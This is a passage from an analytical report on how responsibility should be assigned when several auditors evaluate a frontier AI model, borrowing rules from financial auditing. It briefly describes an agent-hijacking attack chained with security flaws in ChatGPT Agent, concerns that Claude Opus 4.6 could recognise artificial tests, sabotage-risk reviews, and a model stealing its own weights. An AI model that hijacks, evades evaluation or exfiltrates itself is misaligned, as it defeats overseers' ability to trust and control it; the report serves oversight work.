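Several groups have tried to standardise what evaluators disclose, but their standards cover different things. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It mostly concerns whether an evaluator was in a position to make a claim at all. The forum is an industry group, and its chair, according to NPR, is Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which is one of OpenAI's four assessors.

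McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 for developers' own model reports, starting with chemical and biological tests. A developer that follows it explains what each test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results affected decisions. Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards the same year. These describe the auditor as well as the test, with fields for the auditor's identity, scope, method, access to resources, process integrity and review arrangements.

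STREAM would better guide the biosecurity evaluator in describing the experiment, while an audit card would tell the lead auditor more about who ran it and with what access. Both templates supply context for a claim but not the claim itself, so an evaluator could probably fill in either one conscientiously and still conclude that "the model" is within limits.

Governments have started on this too. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, expects such guidance to make evaluations easier to compare.

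### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as sufficient to assess the whole. Usually one person tests a component, and someone else reads the result as a finding about the system or the company.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI initially thought that other protections prevented attackers from exploiting the flaws. Its team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the whole chain succeeded about half the time. A report signed after the first stage might have called both flaws harmless, which would have been reasonable for conventional software but wrong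 for a product that contains an AI agent.

The error can also exaggerate a risk or a benefit. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) cites a randomised trial in which METR found that software developers took longer with AI tools, despite expectations that the tools would save time. Capability in the laboratory did not lead to the expected result at work. Similarly, a model may look dangerous in a biology test with its safeguards off but be much less useful to a novice who has to get past them.

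Auditors can't always test the whole system, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to many interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result. The practical remedy is usually to state in the claim which level was tested. A claim about "this checkpoint, without tools" is fine as long as nobody restates it as a claim about "the product".

### What the observation covered

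A claim can have the right subject and still rest on an incomplete observation. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose that every important record should carry a declared-scope predicate, a device they credit to an earlier source. It has three fields:

1. whether the observation that produced the record completed;
2. the population it came from;
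3. what the observer excluded, with a reason for each class of exclusion.

Their evidence comes from a company that checks public web addresses. The company observed 3,413 addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the response. In 74 of those cases, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the company's instrument would read. A digest (a short code computed from a file to reveal tampering) would be correct for each truncated response, but it would be evidence about only the beginning of the file. Better protection against tampering would not solve this problem.

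Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore keep scope separate from their grades for the integrity of evidence, because an observer can honestly preserve an incomplete record or tamper with a complete one. Under their rule, a record whose scope is undeclared can't support conclusions about anything the observer didn't see.

AI evaluations have many similar failures. A grading program may read only the first part of a long transcript, or a fifth of the test runs may crash and drop out of the average. If the crashes happen mainly on the hardest tasks, which take the model longest, the average will probably misstate its ability. The predicate requires an honest auditor to count the missing runs, though it doesn't prevent these failures, and a dishonest auditor could fill it in falsely.

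### When a claim lapses

An auditor's findings can be accurate but out of date by the time anyone reads the report. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, but OpenAI was expanding the system during the review and patched vulnerabilities afterwards. The reviewers told CNA that they had not verified the fixes. Both their criticisms and their reassuring findings may therefore no longer apply.

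Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings and the conditions under which the findings are valid, and that findings should lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. The claim should therefore include both an expiry date and a list of events that end it early, such as further training, a new tool or a weaker safeguard. An expiry date is enough for slow changes, such as new ways of getting past a safeguard, but a developer can resume training the day after the auditor signs.

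An auditor's claim must also allow for the auditor's own mistakes. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* considers an evaluator that discovers after three months that it configured a test incorrectly. Irregular, which runs cyber evaluations for AI developers, traced its customers' public disclosures of models reaching real systems to one faulty scenario. The commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a receipt, comparable to a record of which software version ran, how it was configured and who approved it. Without a receipt, the evaluator can't tell which of its past claims a fault affects.

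Nobody has settled how large a change to the model or its safeguards has to be before a claim lapses. If any change counts, most claims about a deployed product would last only days, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. Everything auditors signed about one checkpoint would carry over to the next if only a new product name counts. The developer knows best what it changed, but a retest would also delay it. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't obviously resolve this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers' reports should include "any material changes in the risk landscape", and people can disagree about what is material.

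Repeating a small part of the original test might be a sensible compromise if that part can reveal the relevant changes. Retesting Opus 4 only in the strongly nudged setting would have shown no significant change and missed the halving in the other setting. This suggests that materiality depends on the claim, and that the auditor should set the triggers when it signs.

### Rewriting the biosecurity claim

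In the running example, the biosecurity evaluator wrote something like: "We tested the model's biological capabilities and found them within the limits of the developer's safety policy." An answerable version might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Answerable version |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Checkpoint A, safeguards off, web search on |
| Proposition | The model raises the share of novices who complete a planning task by less than 10 percentage points, compared with a search engine |
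| Criteria | The 10-point limit comes from the developer's policy; the whole 95% confidence interval must lie below it |
| Method and access | Randomised trial, 200 novices per group; chat access only, no training data |
| Result | 24 completed the task with the model and 20 without, a difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8) |
| Assurance level | AAL-1 |
| Scope and exclusions | 400 of 412 participants finished and 12 withdrew; no laboratory work, no experts, English only |
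| Validity | Six months, or until any further training or change of tools |
| Evidence | Transcripts and scoring sheets, open to the lead auditor and to a regulator |
| Signatory | The evaluator and its named lead scientist |

The lead auditor can now check the claim without knowing any biology, by comparing the first row with the release notes. The notes list the released model as checkpoint B, which is not the checkpoint in the first row, so the claim does not cover it. The claim had also lapsed when the developer resumed training.

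The lead auditor could then ask for a retest. Someone could also argue that the extra training was irrelevant to biology, but that would be a new claim, which would need its own evidence and signatory.

### Mapping the claims against the risks

Once every claim has a definite subject, the lead auditor can set the claims beside a list of risks and look for blanks. Brundage and colleagues give four categories that frontier AI audits should cover between them, and the running example leaves gaps in all of them:

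| Risk | Claims in the example | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyber skills of checkpoint B; help for novices from checkpoint A | Biological risk of checkpoint B; whether the safeguards work |
| Unintended behaviour | None | Everything |
| Information security | Resistance of the systems holding the weights to a break-in | Theft by an employee |
| Social effects, such as addiction | None | Everything |

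Some blanks may be acceptable. If the developer's policy doesn't mention addiction, for example, a statement that the model meets the policy needs no claim about addiction. But if the policy limits unintended behaviour, the final attestation covers something that none of the three contributing auditors tested, and each can correctly say it was outside their remit.

A map like this can also miss risks that fall between two rows. For example, neither the cyber evaluator nor the security tester asked whether the model could steal its own weights while running inside the company.

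## Who answers for the combined result

In the running example, three contributing auditors kept to their remits, and the lead auditor signed a statement about the whole model, although several risks fell outside everyone's remit. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades when auditing corporate groups. They use three rules for deciding who answers for the combined opinion: sole, divided and joint responsibility.

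### Sole responsibility

Under sole responsibility, the lead auditor answers for the entire opinion, including the parts that depend on other firms' work. This is the rule in *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard makes one person at the lead firm, the group engagement partner, "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting its requirements.

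The partner can hand much of the testing to contributing auditors, but has to stay involved enough to judge whether their evidence supports the opinion. If a contributing auditor breaches the independence rules, the lead has to get the evidence without that auditor.

The lead auditor's report must not mention a contributing auditor unless the law requires it, in which case the report must also say that the mention doesn't diminish the lead's responsibility. The IAASB also allows a mention when the lead can't give a clean opinion and needs to explain that a contributing auditor was unable to finish its work. Contributing auditors remain responsible for their own findings, but a shareholder reading the report usually won't learn who they were.

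The best argument for this rule is that some errors appear only when the parts are combined. One version of this problem is what auditors call aggregation risk, the chance that errors nobody found or corrected add up to an error large enough to matter for the group. The IAASB therefore requires the lead auditor to set a lower error tolerance for each subsidiary than for the group.

The same arithmetic applies to AI audits. Suppose each of three auditors has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that its part is within limits, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Bringing that down to 5% would require each auditor to have an error rate of about 1.7%. A contributing auditor has no particular reason to aim for 1.7%, and may not know how many others there are.

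Under the same standard, the lead auditor also has to check that the group's accounts include every business they should. A subsidiary's auditor can't do this, just as a cyber evaluator can't tell whether anyone is testing for biological risk.

### Divided responsibility

In the United States, a lead auditor can instead divide responsibility with another firm under *AS 1206*. This standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of US-listed companies and inspects their work. The lead must name the other firm in its report, identify the part of the accounts that firm audited, and disclose how large that part is, for example as a percentage of total assets. In the model wording, the lead states that its opinion on a subsidiary audited by the other firm "is based solely on the report of Firm ABC".

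The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, approved the rule in its *Order Granting Approval of Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2022). An earlier version, the PCAOB's *AS 1205*, explained that naming another auditor does not qualify the opinion and only indicates who is responsible for which part of the audit.

The lead can't use this simply to get rid of an awkward subsidiary. Under the current rule:

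- The lead has to tell the other firm in writing that it plans to divide responsibility.
- The other firm has to confirm that it is independent and licensed, and that it performed its audit and issued its own report under PCAOB standards.
- The lead still has to make sure that somebody tests how the subsidiary's accounts fit into the group's, including transactions between the two.
- If the subsidiary uses different accounting rules from its parent, one of the firms has to audit the conversion, and the lead has to disclose which firm did so.
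- If the other firm expressed reservations, the lead has to pass them on unless they are clearly trivial.

A lead that can't meet the conditions for dividing responsibility has to do the necessary work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

The case for dividing responsibility is mostly about honesty. According to Texas McCombs' *For Divided Audit Disclosure, Benefits Can Outweigh Risks*, a US lead auditor that discloses divided responsibility doesn't have to supervise the other firm. A lead auditor that didn't supervise the work has little basis for vouching for it, and readers are better off knowing that. The other firm also has to answer publicly for its own report, which meets the first condition of accountability, an identifiable author.

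The requirement to state how much of the whole another auditor examined would be hard to copy for AI. A subsidiary might hold 12% of a group's assets, but no equivalent figure exists for the biosecurity evaluator's share of a model's safety. Its share of the budget or the testing hours would be easy to calculate but could be very misleading. Instead, the lead auditor would have to list the claims each auditor tested.

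### Joint responsibility

French law requires companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint at least two auditors, from separate firms. They divide the work, review each other's parts and sign one opinion on the whole. If they can't agree, they set out both views in their report. Neither firm is the lead, and both answer to shareholders for mistakes in either firm's part.

Joint audits are supposed to help auditors resist pressure from a client, who has to persuade two firms instead of one. This seems relevant to AI, where developers choose their auditors. In the Brumadinho case, one engineering firm was reluctant to certify the dam and another then declared it stable. If both firms had needed to sign the same declaration, the regulator could have inferred the first firm's doubts from its missing signature.

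The drawback for AI audits is that each signatory would answer for subjects it may know nothing about. Two French accounting firms can check each other's work because both employ accountants, but a penetration tester reviewing a trial with 400 novice biologists will mostly have to trust its findings.

Free-riding is another risk, because firms that issue a joint opinion may each be tempted to leave the work to the others. AI auditors would usually test different things, which limits the problem. A biosecurity evaluator, for example, can't rely on a cyber evaluator to run its trial. Free-riding is more likely on tasks that any of them could do, such as checking that everyone tested the same version of the model.

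### What people propose for AI

Brundage and colleagues come closest to sole responsibility. They accept that few organisations will have all the necessary skills, so they expect subcontracting, with a lead auditor who should "assume responsibility for the whole audit". That includes its scope, assessments, conclusions and reporting. The lead's role changes a lot across their four assurance levels, though:

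| Level | Who audits | The lead's position |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One organisation or a small team | Usually nobody else to answer for |
| AAL-2 | Accredited evaluators, possibly with subcontractors for subjects such as security and biosafety | Coordinates the work and takes responsibility for it |
| AAL-3 | Several accredited auditors, over several years | Can subcontract to specialist teams, but an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit |
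| AAL-4 | One or more leads and many subcontractors, probably with government involvement | May be one lead among several |

The lead's role grows up to AAL-3 and may then be split at AAL-4, where several independently selected teams verify the developer's claims without relying on one another. This makes sense if the developer may be determined to deceive its auditors, because it would otherwise need to fool only one lead. But with several leads, it is unclear who answers for the combined result, especially if they disagree. The French practice of publishing both opinions would be a reasonable default.

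A developer may also hire security testers under a separate contract. Brundage and colleagues still want the lead to see their findings, to avoid gaps in coverage between ordinary security risks, such as theft, and AI-specific ones, such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data). Without those findings, a lead that accepted responsibility for the combined result would be guessing about part of it.

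Article 33 of the EU AI Act already imposes a version of sole responsibility on notified bodies, the organisations that governments designate to assess certain high-risk AI systems. A notified body that subcontracts part of an assessment takes full responsibility for the subcontractor's tasks. It must ensure that the subcontractor meets the requirements for notified bodies, inform its supervising authority, and keep the relevant documents available for five years. These rules would have helped in the Karachi case, where Clean Clothes Campaign says an unaccredited subcontractor inspected the factory.

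Article 33 is a useful model but not a solution for frontier audits. It covers assessments of high-risk systems, which don't automatically include frontier models. The developer has to agree to any subcontracting, which gives it some control over who looks at its system. Article 33 also requires notified bodies to publish a list of their subsidiaries but not of their subcontractors.

### Separating the people who produce facts from those who weigh them

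In a post on third-party risk assessment, Buck, of Redwood Research, distinguishes fact generation from evidence analysis. A security tester who tries to break into a developer's network generates facts, while METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck finds it odd that papers on AI auditing, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, so often conflate the two.

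His main reason is that the skills seem very different. He also expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the facts that matter during the riskiest period, and the developer to report the rest. Whoever does the overall assessment would then be several steps away from any particular test and would gain little from employing the testers.

This is an argument only that the two jobs can be separate, not that they must be. There is some case for requiring separation, because a lead that also ran the cyber tests may be reluctant to conclude that those tests were the weak part of the audit. But people who never run evaluations may not notice when one has gone wrong, and Anthropic lists the ability to notice this among the things it wants from an outside evaluator. METR does both jobs in its *Frontier Risk Report*, by Buck's own classification, so combining them is at least feasible.

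If Buck is right, the best lead auditor might be an organisation that does no testing. It could still take sole responsibility for the combined result, but it would depend more on specialists.

### Does one answerable lead solve the problem?

The argument for a sole lead starts from the claim that separate audits leave gaps that nobody has a duty to notice. That claim looks correct, and OpenAI's four embedded assessments are an example.

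Making one party answer for the gaps may not enable it to close them. Financial auditors have some powers that go with the responsibility. Under the IAASB standard, management has to acknowledge that it must provide all relevant information and unrestricted access to people in the group. If management's restrictions would prevent the lead auditor from giving an opinion, the lead auditor must turn down the engagement, or withdraw where the law allows it.

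An AI auditor with a six-week pilot and a list of approved interviewees has nothing comparable. If it accepted sole responsibility on those terms, it would be answering for areas it wasn't allowed to examine. Such an auditor would do better to refuse to issue an overall conclusion, even if the developer then found a less careful auditor.

The argument also assumes that the lead can judge the specialists, which is its weakest premise. A generalist can compare version numbers, count participants and check whether a confidence interval lies below a limit, but will find it much harder to tell whether a planning task captures what makes a biological weapon difficult to build. *Group audits* (Hoang, Luo and Salterio, 2018), a review of research for accounting standard-setters, found that accountability makes people try harder but can't make up for knowledge they lack. Studies of auditors found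 the same.

The lead could hire a second biologist to advise it, or it could state that it relied on the evaluator's judgement about the task. The second option amounts to dividing responsibility for that one judgement, and it seems more honest than claiming to have checked something the lead couldn't check.

Finally, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead could be a "front" for a subcontractor that does all the real work. They raise this because they want stricter conflict-of-interest rules for leads than for others, and a front would defeat the purpose of those rules. Under such rules, someone who recently left a frontier AI company, for example, might work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow remit but not lead it.

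The risk is that a large accounting firm signs the attestation because customers recognise its name, while a small laboratory plans the audit, runs the tests and drafts the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend partnerships between large firms and specialists, and these are acceptable as long as the lead firm plans the audit and weighs the results itself. One practical test is whether the lead firm can point to any work it rejected, extended or sent back.

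Financial regulators look for similar signs. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, staff may question where a firm issued its report if the location doesn't seem to make sense. The SEC's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* describes leads that gave audit committees the wrong names for the other firms involved because the leads hadn't paid attention to which legal entity was doing the work. A lead that doesn't know who its contributors are probably isn't supervising them closely.

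### Evidence on sole and divided responsibility

When the IAASB was revising its standard in 2003, it had planned to keep divided responsibility as an option because some countries' legal frameworks used it. An international body of securities regulators urged the board to choose whichever approach gave the best audits, and a board member asked whether there was any evidence that one did. The review by Hoang and colleagues addresses that question.

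Hoang and colleagues' review found almost no direct evidence on how sole and divided responsibility affect audit work, so it relies largely on psychology experiments. People who know in advance that they will have to justify their process tend to consider more evidence and examine their own reasoning more critically. These benefits tend to weaken when people answer only for the outcome. Under sole responsibility, the lead auditor gives instructions beforehand and reviews the work, but under divided responsibility it mainly receives a finished report. The review concludes that sole responsibility should lead contributing auditors to produce better work.

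That conclusion depends on their assumption that a lead with sole responsibility gets more involved. The evidence therefore supports supervision rather than sole responsibility in itself, and a lead that signed for everything without supervising anyone would get none of the benefit. Because the experiments study how people behave rather than financial accounts, the finding probably carries over reasonably well to auditors of AI models. One caveat probably carries over too. People who know what their superior wants tend to supply it, so a lead that is visibly anxious to sign before a launch date may get the results it hopes for.

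There is less direct evidence. *Group audits* (Mao, Ettredge and Stone, 2020) examines whether audit quality and price are associated with the lead auditor's decision to accept responsibility. An association would be hard to interpret because lead auditors choose when to accept responsibility. They may divide it when a subsidiary is remote or hard to supervise, and such subsidiaries might have worse accounts either way.

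Texas McCombs describes research by Jaime Schmidt, which found that firms that divide responsibility are less likely to be sued but more likely to be fired. The lower risk of lawsuits fits the IAASB's worry that disclosure lets the lead auditor escape blame, though it may also be fair for a firm to face fewer lawsuits over work it didn't do. Being fired would matter more in AI, where losing a client can also mean losing access to one of the few frontier models. To keep the engagement, an auditor might accept responsibility it can't support.

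### Evidence on naming the participants

A lead auditor can answer for the whole result while the public still learns who else took part, because naming an auditor and dividing responsibility are separate decisions. The United States does this with Form AP. According to the SEC, the PCAOB adopted the form in December 2015 to improve transparency about the engagement partner and the other accounting firms in an audit. The lead auditor files the form separately from the audit report and lists on it each other firm that contributed at least 5% of the audit hours.

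Before Form AP, researchers relied on a narrower disclosure called Form 2. Hoang and colleagues report that Dee, Lulseged and Zhang (2015) found lower audit quality at companies where Form 2 revealed a contributing auditor. But Form 2 only revealed contributing auditors that weren't the lead auditor of any other US-listed company, so the sample probably leaned towards less experienced firms. Hoang and colleagues consider the evidence weak for that reason, and add that researchers couldn't tell whether the lead or the contributing auditor was at fault.

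Form AP also covers experienced firms, so it should give researchers a less lopsided sample. Any link they find between contributing auditors and errors would still be only a correlation, because complicated companies need more auditors and also have more opportunities to make mistakes. The same is true of complicated AI models, so a similar link in AI wouldn't show that audit chains cause errors. But the form would be easy to copy for AI audits, and would at least let researchers look for a link.

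A lead auditor can also sign its findings. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring signatures improves results, and they suggest signatures for AI audits partly as a defence against fronting. The effect could be larger in a field as small as AI auditing, where most of the readers who matter will know the signatory. Requiring signatures could also make scarce experts unwilling to lead audits, and a signature can't prove that the signatory did the work.

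### The checkpoint mismatch under each rule

In the running example, the biosecurity evaluator tested checkpoint A, but the final attestation covered checkpoint B. The three rules would assign responsibility as follows:

| Party | Sole | Divided | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | The whole attestation, including the failure to compare checkpoints | Combining the parts, including the step from A to B | No separate lead; the firm answers as one signatory |
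| Biosecurity evaluator | Its result for A, mainly to the lead | Its result for A, publicly and by name | The whole statement about B |
| Cyber evaluator and security tester | Their own findings, mainly to the lead | Their own findings, publicly and by name | The whole statement about B |
| Developer | Telling the auditors that training had resumed | The same | The same |

If the lead is solely responsible for the combined result, it has no good defence for failing to check which model the evaluator tested. The IAASB standard sets a very similar requirement for financial audits, where the lead must determine whether the financial information a contributing auditor examined is the same information that went into the group's accounts. The evaluator may have to explain to the lead why its report referred only to "the model", but outsiders can hold the lead directly responsible.

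Divided responsibility would probably have exposed the problem if the lead had described the evaluator's work accurately. A statement that the biosecurity conclusion relied solely on a test of checkpoint A would look odd in an attestation about checkpoint B. But if the lead had only written that the evaluator "audited biosecurity", readers would blame the evaluator for a model it never tested. The rule on accounting conversions suggests that somebody has to test whether the result for A still applies to B, and that the attestation should name whoever did.

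If all four organisations were jointly responsible, the evaluator could no longer reply that its result was correct for checkpoint A, because it would have signed a statement about checkpoint B. Each organisation would have a reason to compare the versions, but also a reason to assume that one of the other three had done it.

For this mistake, it seems best to hold the lead auditor solely responsible and to name the contributing auditors publicly. Comparing two identifiers requires no biology, so the lead can't plead a lack of expertise. Naming the evaluator lets other biologists question its trial. If the mistake had instead been a badly designed trial, the lead might fairly say that it had relied on the evaluator's judgement, provided it had said so in the attestation.

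None of the rules excuses the developer, which knew that training had resumed. The IAASB also sets out what the lead must do if it learns something that a contributing auditor's client may not know, and the contributing auditor is issuing its own opinion. The lead must ask the group's management to pass the information on. If management refuses and the matter stays unresolved, the lead must consider advising the contributing auditor not to issue its report yet. An AI lead that heard about the extra training could similarly ask the developer to tell the biosecurity evaluator and, if the developer refused, warn the evaluator to hold its report.

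## When one auditor may rely on another's work

A lead auditor that is responsible for the whole result still can't repeat all of its contributors' work. In the running example, it would need another 400 novices just to redo the biosecurity trial. So it has to decide whether the evaluator's result is good enough to use.

### Reliance, delegation and citation

A lead auditor delegates a test when it asks someone else to run it, sets the terms and supervises the work. It relies on a test when it decides to use the result instead of running the test itself. The two often go together, but a lead auditor can delegate a test and then refuse to rely on the result because the tester did the work badly. It can also rely on a report it had no part in, such as an evaluation that the developer commissioned months earlier.

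A lead auditor can cite a university study as background without vouching for it. But if the lead's conclusion depends on the study being right, the lead has relied on it, even if it appears only in a footnote.

### The conditions in ISSA 5000

ISSA 5000, the IAASB's standard for checking companies' sustainability reports, applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It is a useful guide for AI because a sustainability report can include information from suppliers whose auditors the lead auditor didn't choose. Under the text in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), the rules depend first on whether the lead can be "sufficiently and appropriately involved" in the other firm's work. If it can, the other firm's people join the lead's team, and the lead has to direct them and review their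 work. If it can't, because the firm works under a separate engagement, the firm is "another practitioner" and a different set of conditions applies. The test is whether the lead is able to be involved, so a lead that could have supervised the other firm but did not can't use the second set of conditions.

IAASB and IESBA's *Frequently Asked Questions Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) distinguishes both from an external expert, whom the lead hires for knowledge of a field other than assurance. A biosecurity laboratory could be an expert if the lead hired it, or "another practitioner" if it was already auditing the model for someone else. The distinction matters because the lead has to examine an expert's important assumptions and source data, which is much easier when the expert works for the lead.

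A lead auditor of an AI model could follow six steps, most of which have a counterpart in ISSA 5000:

1. **Check competence and independence.** The other firm has to be competent for the lead's purposes, which may differ from its own. If the lead can't confirm that the firm is independent, the IAASB and IESBA staff say it can't use the firm's assurance work at all. For work that isn't assurance, the lead uses its judgement. The boards have delayed the independence rules for work on suppliers and other companies outside the group until periods that start in July 2028.
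2. **Agree scope and materiality.** Materiality is the size of error that would change a reader's decision. A lead that delegates can settle both in advance. With an existing report, it can only judge whether the scope happens to fit.
3. **Obtain the findings.** The lead needs the procedures and results as well as the conclusion. ISSA 5000 is explicit about this for "one-to-many" reports, which an auditor writes for many users at once. The lead must also judge whether the standard behind such a report was adequate. A published evaluation of a model is rather like a one-to-many report, except that there may be no standard behind it.
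4. **Inspect the working papers.** ISSA 5000 leaves it to the lead to decide whether this is necessary and how far to go.
5. **Repeat a sample of the tests.** The ISSA 5000 conditions for using another practitioner's work don't require this, but it seems worth adding for AI. Many model evaluations are automated, and rerunning part of one is cheap compared with revisiting a factory.
6. **Resolve conflicts.** The lead discusses the findings with the other firm as far as necessary. If it still isn't satisfied, it looks for other ways to get the evidence. If there are none, it has to consider whether the gap limits what it can conclude.

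The size of the sample the lead should repeat depends on how few errors would change the conclusion. The biosecurity claim holds only if the whole confidence interval lies below 10 percentage points. If the evaluator had wrongly failed four of the 200 people who used the model, the top of the interval would rise from about 8 points to just over 10. A lead that rescored 20 of the 400 transcripts at random would have about a 19% chance of picking at least one of those four. The evaluator recorded 176 failures in the group with the model, and rescoring 60 of those at random would raise the chance to about 81%. The lead should therefore sample from the results where a mistake would most affect the conclusion, and it should choose the sample itself.

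### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show these steps in practice. METR had to decide what to check and what to accept, as an auditor relying on another auditor's work would, although these reviews aren't audit chains because Anthropic wrote the analysis. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR.

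METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would take actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also judged the redactions, and thought that disclosing the passages would somewhat harm Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm to itself.

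METR still had to take a good deal on trust:

- Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. It said that a basic human review had found the missing ones no more worrying than the rest. With this and other information about the scans, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.
- METR wanted to know why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Anthropic gave an explanation in private, and METR dropped the objection.

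METR labels objections like the second "resolved by private correspondence", so readers at least know that an answer exists and that they haven't seen it. When Anthropic privately disclosed methodological problems with one experiment, however, METR became slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the others.

METR disagreed with Anthropic on two main points. It suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial tests, which would weaken the evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. It also thought Anthropic had done little to establish the upper limits of the model's abilities, because the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

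In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also discussed the survey. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

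Five of the employees had first chosen a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. In March, METR wrote that all five had then changed their answers to negative ones. By May, Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the earlier statement was inaccurate. METR was as careful as could reasonably be expected, but it made this error because it was working from someone else's summary. Even in May it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A lead auditor should ask to see records like these sixteen survey forms and five message threads, which would not take long to read.

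METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It relied instead on its own measurements of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field. ISSA 5000 would call this performing alternative procedures. A lead auditor that quoted only METR's agreement would wrongly suggest that METR had found Anthropic's analysis adequate.

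METR published two versions of the May review. One describes the risk report as METR received it, and the other drops the objection about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first and promised a further update if the final changes affected its opinions. Publishing both was a good decision because the error would otherwise have gone unrecorded after the correction.

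Both 2026 reviews also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their publication. METR wants future agreements to limit this power to redactions. During Anthropic's review of the March text, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but METR says none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. METR accepted a similar condition for GPT-5.6 Sol: OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. A lead auditor that relies on a report of this kind should ask what was removed at the developer's request and whether the developer has blocked any other reports.

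Who can request a review also matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, may request an external review of the company's risk reports. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 edition.

### When the developer attests to what its staff said

Auditors also rely on what employees tell them, and Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI has unusually detailed rules for this. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that any follow-up on confidential information has to go through OpenAI. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

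Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two days in August. Apollo needs a formal attestation or independent confirmation before it can publish this, so there are three possibilities:

- OpenAI attests that this happened, and Apollo publishes it as OpenAI's statement.
- Apollo finds a two-day gap in the monitoring records and publishes that as its own finding.
- OpenAI declines to attest and the records don't settle the matter. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

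There is a reasonable case for the rule, because the engineer may have misremembered or may have been talking about a system that somebody else runs. An attestation replaces her remark with a statement that the company has to stand behind. But the attestation is still the developer's claim, and Apollo adds little by passing it on. Financial auditors also collect written statements from management, but under their standards those statements can't replace other evidence.

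The bigger problem is that OpenAI has more reason to attest to reassuring information than to embarrassing information, so the staff evidence that reaches the public will probably look better than what Apollo heard. Apollo's right to report refusals helps, particularly if Apollo reports how many there were and which of its four claims each one affected. A lead auditor that relies on Apollo's report should count the attested passages as OpenAI's evidence and the independently established ones as Apollo's.

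### Two ways to treat a supplier

An auditor may also depend on a supplier that nobody in the chain has audited. Accountants deal with this in SOC 2 reports, which examine a company's controls for protecting its customers' data. If the company keeps the data on a cloud provider's servers, some of the important controls belong to the provider. The report can treat those controls in one of two ways.

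Under the inclusive method, the report covers the provider's relevant controls, the provider signs its own statement about them, and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the report names the provider's service and excludes the provider's controls, but lists the ones that the company assumes are in place. The auditor still tests how the company monitors the provider. Carve-outs are more common, partly because a large cloud provider has little reason to give every customer's auditor access.

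Suppose the cyber evaluator in the running example runs its tests on a contractor's servers. With the inclusive method, the contractor would describe how it isolates the servers, which model version it loads and how it keeps the logs. Somebody would then test this, for example by checking from inside the environment that nothing outside is reachable. With the carve-out method, the evaluator's report might include a passage like this:

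> A contractor operates the test servers. We did not test its controls. In reaching our results, we assumed that the servers had no internet connection, that the contractor ran the version the developer supplied, and that nobody altered the logs.

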